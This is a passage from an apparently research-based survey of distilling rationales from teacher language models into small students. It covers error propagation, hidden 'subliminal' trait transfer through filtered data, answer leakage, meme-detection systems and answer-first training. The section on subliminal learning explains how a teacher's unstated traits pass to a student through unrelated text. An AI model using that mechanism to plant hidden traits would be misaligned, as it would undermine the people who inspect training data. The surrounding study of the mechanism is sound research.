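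In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran the closest test on newer models. They gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In some versions they changed the result of one calculation, padded the solution with irrelevant remarks, or added a line that attributed a false equation to the problem's author. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models.

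| Model | Wrong calculation | Irrelevant remarks | False claim by the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −6 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | +2 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | 0 | −17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −4 | +2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Small models usually carried the wrong number forward, while the large ones often recalculated it. Each figure is based on 100 problems, so a change of a few points may be due to chance. The middle column is an easy test because the padded text still contained the whole correct solution, including the answer.

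These results are bad news for small students, the models that engineers most want to train on rationales. They are only partly reassuring for large models, because arithmetic, unusually, lets a model check a rationale by redoing the sum from the question. A model cannot use the post to check a rationale's claim that the weather service has denied the shark sighting.

Errors in a solution that the model must continue are also different from errors in worked examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that Qwen2.5 models solved ordinary maths problems about as well without examples as with them. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model, which suggests that it hardly used them. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, did gain from examples, as did GPT-3.5 on base-9 sums, where it scored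 7.2% without any.

Even so, noise in the prompt can hurt newer models. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five examples with false rationales barely changed accuracy, but forty nearly halved it on date questions and school maths. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that adding random documents to the prompt can sharply lower the accuracy of strong reasoning models. The harm seems to have shrunk for large models on problems they can already solve, and nobody seems to have measured it properly in other cases.

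### Faults that appear after training

Faulty training data changes the student permanently, unlike a faulty prompt, which affects only one answer. Dankers and Raunak (2025) studied this in translation models in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a large teacher on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages, and then had it translate the source sentences again. A smaller student trained on the teacher's translations, and an otherwise identical baseline model trained on the original ones.

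The students translated better than the baselines overall but hallucinated more. "Hallucination" here means a translation detached from its source, which is a cruder fault than an invented fact. Students produced 31% more translations that repeated the same pair of words at least ten times, although the increase varied widely and Polish to English showed none. They also produced 13.8% more stock translations, meaning sentences that a model gives for at least five different sources. Both faults are rare, and both percentages are relative increases.

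Only the stock translations seem to have come from the teacher, which produced the most of them. The baseline produced the fewest, and the student fell in between. The teacher looped less often than either small model, so the student can't simply have copied its loops. Learning from the teacher's text somehow worsened the small model's own tendency to loop. The dementia student models described earlier may have had a similar problem.

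Students were also more likely than baselines to have memorised their training data. Of the translations they reproduced exactly, students could complete a 57% larger share than baselines could after seeing at most three-quarters of the source. One student had learned to add the name of a website that was missing from the shortened source.

However, students beat both the baseline and the teacher on the worst sentence pairs in the original data. Bad translations like these are mostly haphazard, and neither the teacher nor the student reproduced them faithfully, as expected of random errors in a large training set.

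The rise in loops is also fairly easy to prevent. Dankers and Raunak tuned the teacher for 200 more steps on sentences it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the original data. The tuned teacher's students produced 59% fewer loops than the original students, with almost no change in translation quality. The same extra training on random sentences didn't help. When the teacher searched more widely for its best translation, instead of always taking the likeliest next word, its students produced fewer loops than the baseline. The 31% figure therefore depends on how the teacher generates the training data.

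*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of distillation in which a student language model writes an answer and a teacher model scores it by the probabilities it assigns to the text. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per question from each student. On 22% to 66% of questions, depending on the models and the subject, the loss was lower for a wrong attempt than for a right one, so training would have pushed the student towards the error. Larger teachers were only slightly better, and sometimes worse. Distillation from an ordinary teacher of 8 billion parameters lowered a Qwen student's accuracy on one maths set from 52.6% to 50.2%. When Zhan and colleagues first tuned the teacher to write more like a small model, the student reached 61.5%.

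They then tuned teachers in the opposite direction, rewarding them for both right answers and distance from a small model. One such Gemma teacher scored 79.1% on commonsense questions, about the same as before, but its student's score fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. A teacher's test score therefore doesn't guarantee that a student can learn from that teacher.

Zhan and colleagues read the failed students' answers and found many fluent, confident falsehoods. They suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the teacher to guess, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and that distillation passed this overconfidence on to the students. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. They didn't measure either model's confidence, and instead cite a wide gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts is right and how often the majority is. On a set of very hard questions, the Gemma student's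 gap was already 33 points before distillation, and it was 34 afterwards.

Some students also reached the right answer, began to check it and switched to a wrong one. This fault almost certainly didn't come from the teachers, which kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time when given the same opening.

### Training on probabilities instead of single words

One response to false certainty is to show the student how uncertain the teacher was. A language model chooses each word from a list of probabilities. Suppose a teacher has written "The weather service has" and gives "not" a probability of 50%, "denied" 30% and "confirmed" 20%. If it picks "confirmed", the text records only that word, and a student trained on the text alone reaches zero loss there when it gives "confirmed" a probability of 100%.

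Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, add a second term that compares the student with the whole list:

total loss = single-word loss + α × soft loss

soft loss = −Σ tᵢ ln sᵢ

Here tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word i, and α sets the weight of the second term. In the example, a student that matches the teacher has a soft loss of 1.03. A student that gives "confirmed" 98% and the other two words 1% each has a soft loss of 3.69. The loss now penalizes certainty, provided that the teacher was uncertain. But a teacher that gives 95% to a false "confirmed" passes on its mistake more precisely than before.

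Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, each with a larger teacher from its own family. They trained the students on general instructions and then had them summarise two sets of news articles. At the highest weight tried for each student, the score for how well the articles supported the summaries was 0.2 to 2.4 points higher than with training on single words alone, across all three students and both sets of articles. A second measure, which uses the model's attention to the article to detect unsupported passages, rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three.

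The benefit is therefore small at best, and its cause is uncertain. The soft loss also gives the student information from a larger and better model, which could improve summaries whether or not it reduces overconfidence. A comparison with probabilities smoothed by a fixed rule, without a teacher, would have separated the two effects. The tests also covered only faithfulness to an article in the prompt, and a rationale about last night's shark has no such article.

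Comparing whole lists of probabilities can also be impractical. The teacher and student must have the same vocabulary, and commercial models often provide only the text of a rationale, without the probabilities.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up faults that, unlike those discussed so far, are not visible in the training text. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, as described in *Mechanist* (2026), researchers tune or instruct a copy of a model to have some trait, such as a fondness for owls. This teacher then writes something unrelated, typically sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard anything with a possible link to the trait. A second copy of the original model trains on the rest and also comes to favour owls. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the effect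 also occurs with code and with written reasoning, which is closer to rationales.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theory. Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher's trait is a small shift away from them. That shift slightly alters everything the teacher writes, including the numbers. When the student trains to reproduce those numbers, its parameters move partly in the direction of the same shift, so it acquires the trait. A model that started from different parameters would reproduce the numbers through different adjustments. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters.

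Tang and colleagues have since found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, though the effect was much weaker without it in their tests. They worked with small models and counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. With two copies of one Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median rise in the animal's probability in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had read their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different designs, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

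Many systems that train on rationales use GPT-3.5 as the teacher and BERT as the student. BERT is a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions and has at most a few hundred million parameters. It shares no starting parameters with GPT-3.5 and differs in design, vocabulary and training data. No adjustment to BERT corresponds to a shift in GPT-3.5, so the theory predicts no hidden transfer. Tang and colleagues found weak effects in pairs that were far more alike, since all the models predicted the next word and had similar vocabularies.

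BERT usually receives the rationale as an input, which makes hidden transfer even less likely because the theory depends on imitation. The risk is more realistic when an engineer trains one copy of a model to reproduce rationales written by another copy.

Different starting parameters don't protect BERT from anything the rationales express in words, including a slant towards one verdict. Removing the most explicit statements may not prevent this. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

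## Showing the teacher the right answer first (Mr.Harm)

An engineer who already has correct labels can try to keep the teacher's bias out of its rationales by giving it the label and asking only for the reasons. Mr.Harm, a 2023 system for detecting harmful memes, works this way.

### Distilling step-by-step

In the best-known earlier method, Distilling step-by-step, the teacher had to work out the answer itself. Hsieh and colleagues gave the teacher, PaLM, about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, followed by a new question. PaLM wrote a rationale and an answer, and the student learned to produce each as a separate task.

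The main result was how little data and how small a model the method needed. On ANLI, a hard set of sentence pairs, a student with 770 million parameters beat PaLM after training on 80% of the examples. The same student trained on labels alone struggled to match PaLM even with all of them. On e-SNLI, an easier set, a student with 220 million parameters beat PaLM with 0.1% of the examples. These results show that a small model trained for one task can beat a large general model given only examples in its prompt, but not that the student reasons better than its teacher.

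The choice of teacher mattered too. The smaller student scored 48.15% on ANLI with rationales from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, close to the 49.58% it reached with PaLM's. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-NeoX's rationales raised accuracy only from 62.63% to 63.00%, while PaLM's raised it to 65.50%. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that PaLM wrote better rationales, but they didn't measure the rationales' quality and left its effect to future work.

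Because PaLM was not given the true labels, its rationale could support one label while the student was trained to predict the other on the same example. Showing the teacher the true label removes that conflict.

### How Mr.Harm works

A meme can combine a harmless picture with a harmless sentence and still be an insult. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Beneath the Surface*, built Mr.Harm to catch such combinations. Training has four steps:

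1. A captioning program describes the picture in words, because the teacher, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, reads only text.
2. ChatGPT receives the meme's text, the caption and the true label, and writes a short rationale for that label. The prompt tells it not to state the label outright and not to rely on its imagination.
3. The student, a T5 model with about 220 million parameters and an added component for images, goes through the memes ten times and learns to write the rationales.
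4. The same student goes through them another 30 times and learns to output only "harmful" or "harmless".

In the earlier notation, the student first trains to lower the rationale loss ℓ(f(x), r) and then the label loss ℓ(f(x), y), whereas Hsieh and colleagues lowered both at once. After training, the student reads the meme and gives a label without using ChatGPT or a rationale.

Lin and colleagues used three public datasets. Harm-C and Harm-P originally had three levels of harm, which they merged into two.

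| Dataset | Subject | Training memes | Test memes (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | COVID-19 | 3,013 | 124 / 230 |
| Harm-P | US politics | 3,020 | 173 / 182 |
| FHM | Hate speech, released by Facebook | 8,500 | 250 / 250 |

The next table gives macro-F1 in per cent. MaskPrompt is a 2022 system that passes the meme's text and a caption to a language model with over 300 million parameters.

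| System | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 66.86 | 60.27 | 57.72 |
| MaskPrompt | 81.51 | 87.09 | 65.24 |
| Mr.Harm without rationale training | 81.44 | 88.17 | 73.41 |
| Mr.Harm | 85.43 | 89.57 | 75.10 |

Mr.Harm beat MaskPrompt by 9.9 points on FHM, but only 1.7 of those points came from the rationales, since the student scored 73.41 without them. The rationales added 1.4 points on Harm-P and 4.0 on Harm-C.

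MaskPrompt's macro-F1 of 65.24 on FHM is also hard to believe, because it is too low for the reported accuracy of 72.98%. That accuracy means about 135 errors in 500 memes. With 250 memes in each class, macro-F1 would be lowest if all the errors fell in one class, and it would still be 70.9. The reported score therefore can't come from one set of predictions on these memes under the usual formula. It may come from other test memes, another formula or an average over very uneven runs. Mr.Harm's lead in accuracy on FHM is only 2.4 points.

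The gains from rationale training are also small in absolute terms, at ten more correct memes on Harm-C, five on Harm-P and nine on FHM. Each accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.0 points, so no single gain is convincing, although accuracy rose on all three datasets. Lin and colleagues say their results are averages over ten runs, but all six accuracies behind these gains correspond to whole numbers of correct memes, which would be unlikely for averages.

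It is also unclear what the student gained from the rationales. Every rationale argues for the true label, so learning to write them partly teaches the student the labels again, with ten extra passes through the data. Training on one stock rationale for all harmful memes and another for all harmless ones would have shown whether the rationales' content mattered.

### Whether the label filters out bad rationales

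Lin and colleagues argue that when the prompt contains the true label, "invalid rationales are naturally filtered out". But their method has no step that discards rationales, and they didn't grade the ones ChatGPT wrote.

The label largely determines which side ChatGPT's rationale takes. This helps, because without the label ChatGPT was wrong on 28% of the test memes in Harm-C, 39% in Harm-P and 40% in FHM. But if the training memes were equally hard, ChatGPT was justifying a verdict it wouldn't have reached for up to two-fifths of them, with only a caption to go on. It is most likely to have lacked a good reason for those memes.

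Models that are shown an answer first often argue for it, whether or not it is right. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters a randomly chosen wrong answer in place of the right one. The model's reasoning ended at that answer for 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions, compared with about 14% expected by chance. A larger model might do this less often, but engineers can also explicitly ask a model to argue both sides. *EVL-MCoT* (2026) has a model explain why a meme is hateful and then why the same meme is benign, several times each. ExplainHM, a successor to Mr.Harm that scored higher, also relies on a model's ability to argue for either label.

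A fluent explanation can still support its answer poorly. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 the right answers to commonsense puzzles and asked it to explain them. Human raters found its explanations as grammatical as human-written ones, for easy and hard puzzles alike. On the hard puzzles, though, they judged the human explanation better at supporting the answer in more than 46% of cases. One puzzle asks what was hard if Helen was curious about how the ball broke the window. The answer is the window, since a hard ball would leave nothing to be curious about. GPT-3 wrote that a hard thing is likely to break a softer thing it hits, which supports "ball". So even when the teacher is given the right answer, its rationale may support the wrong one.

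Newer models still invent details when they're shown the right answer first. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) told three models the true label of each meme and forbade them to "express doubt about it". A fourth model merged their explanations into one rationale. Two people reviewed 330 of these rationales and found errors, including demographic or contextual details invented where the picture offered little evidence. The paper doesn't give a rate. GPT-5.4 mini scored the rationales above 9 out of 10 for both coherence and agreement with the human-corrected versions, which suggests serious errors weren't common.

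A grader without corrected versions to compare against would be less reliable. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers, but only 29.7% when GPT-5.4 mini added an ordinary justification to each answer. Rejections of right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, so the justifications mostly made the models more willing to accept any answer. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more of the wrong answers. A model used to screen label-conditioned rationales, which a teacher writes after seeing the label, could therefore accept many bad ones.

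The label may also be wrong. Saha, Suresh and colleagues cite earlier work that found inconsistent labels in FHM. A teacher that has to justify every label will also produce justifications for the wrong ones. If the teacher chose its own labels instead, the engineer could check the examples where they differ from the dataset's. There would be many to check, since GPT-5.5 scored only 71.7 in macro-F1 on FHM in their tests, without training on the dataset.

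In Lin and colleagues' error analysis, the student invented a reason why a harmless meme was offensive. The meme was a complaint that American education had declined since Jimmy Carter created the Department of Education. After the first stage of training, the student wrote that the text "contains derogatory and offensive statement" about Carter, and the finished system labelled the meme harmful. The student had used the same words for a crude anti-Muslim meme, where they were accurate. It had probably learned them as a stock phrase for harmful memes, although two examples can't establish that. Lin and colleagues suggest that such rationales could help people check the system's verdicts. But the student writes them before it is trained on labels, so they may have little to do with the final verdict.

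The paper's other example of an error has a simpler cause. The student called the meme harmless because it failed to recognise members of the Ku Klux Klan in a photograph. More background knowledge about images would help, but better rationales might not.

### Answer leakage

Label-conditioned rationales are much more dangerous when the student reads them as input. In answer leakage, the training rationales reveal the true label, so the student learns to rely on them in a way that fails after training.

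Suppose an engineer gave Mr.Harm's rationales to the student along with the memes. ChatGPT had instructions not to name the label, but an explanation of how a meme mocks Muslims leaves little doubt about the label. Nearly every training rationale supports the true label, so a rationale's log-odds weight is very large. The student could then bring its loss almost to zero by working out which label the rationale supports and ignoring the meme.

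When the system is in use, the true label is unknown, so ChatGPT has to choose a label itself. On Harm-P it was right 61% of the time. A student that had learned to repeat ChatGPT's labels would have the same accuracy, whereas Mr.Harm's student reached 88% accuracy without any rationales.

Less extreme trust also does damage. For example, a student might be 80% sure from the meme alone that it is harmless, then read a rationale for "harmful" whose errors are independent of its own.

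| Reliability the student assumes | Chance of "harmful" afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.99, learned from leaking rationales | 96% |
| 0.61, ChatGPT's accuracy on Harm-P | 28% |

The engineer may not notice the problem before release, because the student will score almost perfectly on the validation memes if the teacher also saw the labels when writing their rationales. To avoid this, the teacher has to write the training rationales without seeing the label, as it will in use.

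Rationales written by people can leak the label too. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that a model could label e-SNLI almost perfectly from the human rationales alone. The paper attributes this to leakage, since annotators had followed different instructions for each label. Leakage also distorts measures of quality that score a rationale by how much it helps a model predict the label. *RORA* (2024) notes that a bad rationale can score very highly on such a measure by restating the label. But leakage isn't the only reason rationales help as inputs. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), background facts chosen to avoid giving away the answer also improved a model's predictions.

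Mr.Harm avoids answer leakage because its student takes only the meme as input, both in training and in use, so it can't depend on rationales that later get worse. It may even help that the rationales always argue for the correct label, because learning to write them moves the student's parameters towards the correct labels. Invented reasons can still affect those parameters, but the second stage trains on the labels alone and can correct some of the damage.

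But using rationales only as targets isn't always safe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 maths problems. For the first set it was given only the problems. For the second it was also given the answers and asked for reasoning that would reach them. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set. The first copy scored 95.1% on a standard maths test and the second 78.9%. Solutions written towards a known answer often stated it early and then justified it. The second copy learned to do the same, which doesn't help a model that hasn't been given the answer. When they told the teacher to derive the answer before stating it, the score recovered to 90.7%.

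Lee and colleagues found no such penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Mr.Harm's task is closer to those tests, since its student chooses between two labels without writing any reasoning first.

When Lin and colleagues trained the student to write a rationale and then the label in a single output, macro-F1 fell to between 56 and 60 on all three datasets. They suspect that the student's invented rationales misled it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version that wrote the label first, before any rationale could mislead it, also did badly. It scored 63.32 on Harm-P and 65.77 on FHM, far below the student trained on labels alone. Part of the drop may come from the imbalance that Shi and colleagues found between a long rationale and a short label.

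## Tying the student's answer to its rationale, or shielding it (SCOTT and Post-Semantic-Thinking)

Label-conditioned rationales can also be empty. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked 100 randomly chosen rationales that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. GPT-3 was given the right answer each time, but 42 of its rationales gave no information beyond the question, and 37 didn't justify the answer. The paper doesn't say whether these groups overlap, so between 42% and 79% of the rationales had at least one of the two faults.

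One question was whether a Bengal cat can survive eating only pancakes, and GPT-3's whole explanation was that it can't. Another was whether material from an aloe plant is sometimes enclosed in petroleum products. GPT-3 wrote that aloe is a plant, plants are made of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms, but it didn't mention that aloe products can come in plastic bottles. Both rationales are factually correct, but a student would learn nothing from either.

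A student trained on many such rationales can learn to write one but ignore it, answering directly from the question. SCOTT, a method by Wang and colleagues in which the student writes a rationale and then an answer, tries to prevent this by changing both how the teacher writes rationales and how the student is trained.

### Contrastive decoding

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest next word. SCOTT's teacher instead calculates each word's probability twice, once with the true answer y in the prompt and once with a wrong answer y′, or none at all. It then picks the word with the highest

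score = ln P(word | x, y) + ln [P(word | x, y) / P(word | x, y′)]

where both probabilities also depend on the words written so far. The first term keeps the text fluent, and the second rewards words that the true answer makes more likely. (Contrastive denoising, the method for repairing prompts, is unrelated.)

Suppose the teacher is explaining why the shark post is false and has written "The post". The probabilities here are invented.

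| Next word | Probability if told "false" | Probability if told "true" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| recycles | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| plagiarises | 0.02 | 0.001 | −0.92 |

Greedy decoding would choose "shows", which fits either verdict. Contrastive decoding chooses "recycles", which begins to give a reason. The true answer raises the probability of "plagiarises" the most, making it 20 times as likely as it is otherwise, but it is still too unlikely to be chosen.

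The method needs access to word probabilities, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, which they could run themselves. Three people rated 100 of its StrategyQA rationales. Contrasting the correct answer with a wrong one raised the share of rationales that gave new information from 65% to 82%, and the share that supported the answer from 48% to 63%.

The raters didn't judge whether the rationales were true, and the score doesn't favour true ones. One rationale that the raters preferred to the greedy version explains why a dozen pickles aren't good for high blood pressure. It gives the recommended daily limit of sodium as 2,400 mg and the sodium in the pickles as 0.5 g, which is about a fifth of the limit, so the figures support the opposite answer.

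### Counterfactual training

The second remedy teaches the student to obey the rationale:

1. The teacher receives a wrong answer as if it were right and writes a rationale r′ for it.
2. The student reads the question and r′, and trains to give the wrong answer y′ that r′ supports.
3. The student also trains in the ordinary way, writing the sound rationale r and then the true answer y.

total loss = −ln P(r, y | x) − ln P(y′ | x, r′)

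For example, the true answer to whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat is no. The student is also trained to answer yes when given a rationale in which the wildcat is a predator of the jackrabbit. Since the same question has two answers, the student can't get both right without reading the rationale. The second term covers only the answer, so the student never practises writing the false rationale. A marker at the start of each example also identifies it as factual or counterfactual. CoPeD, the method of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025), uses wrong rationales differently.

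Wang and colleagues trained T5 students with 3 billion parameters on StrategyQA and three other datasets: CSQA (commonsense questions with five options), CREAK (true or false claims about people and things) and QASC (science questions with eight options). To measure consistency, they trained another model, the simulator, to predict the student's answers and calculated

consistency = accuracy with the question and rationale − accuracy with the question alone

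A high score means the rationale helps an outsider predict the student's answer. The measure is called leakage-adjusted simulatability, but the paper's formula doesn't adjust for leakage, so a rationale that simply states the answer also scores well.

The table gives consistency in percentage points for Wang and colleagues' students, averaged over five training runs. The last column compares the accuracy of ordinary distillation and the full method.

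| Dataset | Ordinary distillation | Contrastive decoding only | Counterfactual training only | Both | Accuracy, ordinary to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 10.6 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 17.9 | 75.2% to 75.4% |
| StrategyQA | 19.4 | 20.8 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 61.5% to 60.8% |
| CREAK | 16.2 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 79.9% to 78.5% |
| QASC | 41.4 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 45.3 | 65.0% to 63.5% |

The two remedies together raised consistency on every dataset. Counterfactual training alone did not raise it on CREAK or QASC, perhaps because it needs rationales that clearly favour one answer. Accuracy stayed level on CSQA and fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points elsewhere. Wang and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, and the small loss is acceptable if the explanations can be trusted.

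### The cost of obedience

To test more directly how much the students relied on their rationales, Wang and colleagues replaced half the words in each rationale at random and had the student answer from the damaged text. On CSQA, accuracy fell by 12.3 points for the ordinary student and 61.0 points for the full SCOTT student, which left SCOTT at about 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing. On CREAK, accuracy fell by 7.7 and 17.4 points, respectively.

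Wang and colleagues consider this sensitivity a success because it means that the rationale affects the answer. They also gave the students new rationales that the teacher had written for the true answers. SCOTT's accuracy rose by 24.6 points to 100% on CSQA and by 20.1 points to nearly 99% on CREAK. They present this as evidence that people could improve the model by correcting its rationales, but these rationales leaked the answer, so the test mainly confirms that the student repeats whatever answer its rationale supports. A person who corrected one false step without knowing the answer would probably help less.

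The same sensitivity is a danger when the teacher is unreliable. Counterfactual training rewards the student for following arguments that the teacher made up for wrong answers, which is the opposite of teaching it to discount bad rationales. Wang and colleagues also damaged the rationales with random words, an unusual kind of damage. They didn't test rationales that were fluent but false, which are more likely in practice.

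Wang and colleagues' most accurate student on all four datasets had learned from rationales written by people. It also relied least on its own rationales, losing only 1.1 points on CSQA when half their words were replaced. The researchers suspect that it was exploiting shortcuts between questions and answers. They may be right, but answering directly from the question also protects a student from its own bad explanations.

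### Answering before explaining

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Semantic-Thinking*, chose that protection. Their student gives its answer first and the rationale afterwards, so a false step comes too late to change the answer. The two orders split the same probability in different ways:

rationale first: P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

answer first: P(r, y | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

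The order wouldn't matter for a perfect model, but a small student often writes a poor rationale. Answering first also saves time, because the student can stop once it has answered. Chen and colleagues found this at least 50 times faster.

Their second change concerns wording. A student that learns a rationale as a target normally has to reproduce the teacher's exact words, although other words could make the same argument. Post-Semantic-Thinking replaces the written rationale with a single placeholder token after the answer. The student's internal list of numbers at that token, A, should match the list that it produces after reading the teacher's full rationale, B. Training aims to raise their cosine similarity,

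A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The paper gives this expression as a loss to be lowered, which would push A and B apart, so a minus sign is presumably missing. A student could also satisfy the objective by producing nearly the same numbers for every rationale, and the method includes no comparison with other rationales to discourage this.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the teacher, gave it the correct answers, and tested two student models with 700 to 774 million parameters on 12 tasks. These averages come from the accuracies they report for each task.

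| Training | GPT2-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 30.7% | 32.5% |
| Rationale and answer as separate tasks | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| Answer, then rationale | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| Answer, then meaning of rationale | 37.0% | 38.9% |

Answering first beat explaining first by 5.4 points with both students. Much of that gap arose because explaining first hurt the students, which scored 3.7 and 5.6 points lower than with training on labels alone. The full method beat labels alone by 2.6 points with GPT2 and 0.8 with T5. Two-fifths of the GPT2 gain came from questions about dates. The scores on those questions are consistent with a test set of 111, so the improvement would be 14 more correct answers.

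Matching the rationale's meaning added about one point over using the answer-first order alone. *ThinkAnswer Loss*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues, later used a similar split, matching the rationale loosely on meaning and the answer strictly. But the student in Post-Semantic-Thinking is trained to produce only a placeholder where its explanation would be, so a user has no explanation to read.

### Later comparisons of the two orders

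Studies of classification mostly favour answering first. In the dementia experiments by Su and colleagues, a second student scored 0.676 with the rationale first, 0.788 with the label first and 0.771 with labels alone, a pattern much like the first student's. Their error analysis suggests that the content of the teacher's rationales also hurt performance, besides any mistakes in the student's own writing. The best rationale-first student wrongly flagged 86 people, compared with 26 for the best label-only student. The rationale-first student gave weight to signs of general ill health, such as eye disease and ulcers, which don't separate future patients from others of the same age. The teacher already knew the outcomes when it explained them, so it could cite signs that seem to explain a diagnosis but are also common among people who never develop dementia.

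*GenCLS++* (2025) also found that, on a task about why a writer had edited a sentence, a model trained to give the class first was more accurate than one that reasoned first. The order matters less in large models that are only prompted. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), changing the order significantly changed GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of answering first, but did not significantly change Gemini 1.5's on any.

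It is less obvious why a rationale should help when it comes after the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that it amplifies the loss where the student leans towards a wrong answer, because the student then gives more probability to a rationale for that answer than to the teacher's. This would concentrate training on hard cases. But during training the student is given the correct answer before it predicts the rationale, even when it would have answered differently. The larger loss on those cases may only mean that they are hard to explain.

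In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested what such a rationale contributes. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to label chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe, and varied the text that followed the label.

| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason written for another prompt | 80.3% |
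| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

Extra length alone didn't help, but even a reason written for the wrong prompt recovered about two-fifths of the gain. The student may therefore benefit partly from practice on varied, relevant text, not just from learning why a particular prompt is unsafe. The full gain of 4.0 points may also be overstated, because the verdict-only model did 1.7 points better with a different training setting that the researchers didn't try on the model trained with reasons. These results come from training a small add-on to the model. When Alderete and colleagues trained all the parameters, the gain was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

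Explaining before answering is easier to justify when the steps help the student find the answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. Models distilled from a larger model's reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, often correcting a mistake, compared with about 25% for other models. A student that had to answer first could not have made those corrections.

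A simple model shows when each order is better. Let p be the student's accuracy straight from the post, q the chance that the rationale it writes supports the right label, and s the share of posts on which it follows the rationale. If those posts are typical,

accuracy = s × q + (1 − s) × p

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, a student that always follows its rationale is right 70% of the time, and one that ignores it is right 80% of the time. Following the rationale more closely helps only when q is greater than p. That is common in arithmetic, where working through the steps improves the answer. It is less likely for the shark post, where a small model can invent a denial from the weather service, and writing it down does not improve the answer.

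### What the explanation can show

Platforms may want to know why a model removed a post, so accuracy isn't the only consideration. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a rationale as faithful if information passes through it on the way from the prompt to the answer. An answer-first rationale can't meet this standard, because the student has already answered when it starts to explain. Wang and colleagues rejected the answer-first order for that reason.

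In an example from Chen and colleagues, their answer-first student correctly answered that the Statue of Liberty would be visible if submerged in the Bohai Sea, a shallow sea off China. Its explanation then began with an apology and argued that the answer was "actually no", partly because of the curvature of the Earth. Answering first had protected the answer from this faulty reasoning, but a moderator who relied on the explanation would have overturned a correct decision.

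Contradictions like this may be uncommon. In Alderete and colleagues' tests, another model recovered the verdict from the reason alone 97.6% of the time, with the verdict words hidden. As they point out, this shows only that the reason is consistent with the verdict.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rationales written before the answer helped a second model predict the first one's answers far more than explanations written afterwards, which helped only modestly. Part of that advantage may be leakage, since step-by-step reasoning usually ends with a stated conclusion. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured the probability a medical model gave its eventual answer before it had written anything. Distillation lowered that probability from 0.75 to 0.64, so the student wasn't just justifying a choice it had already made.

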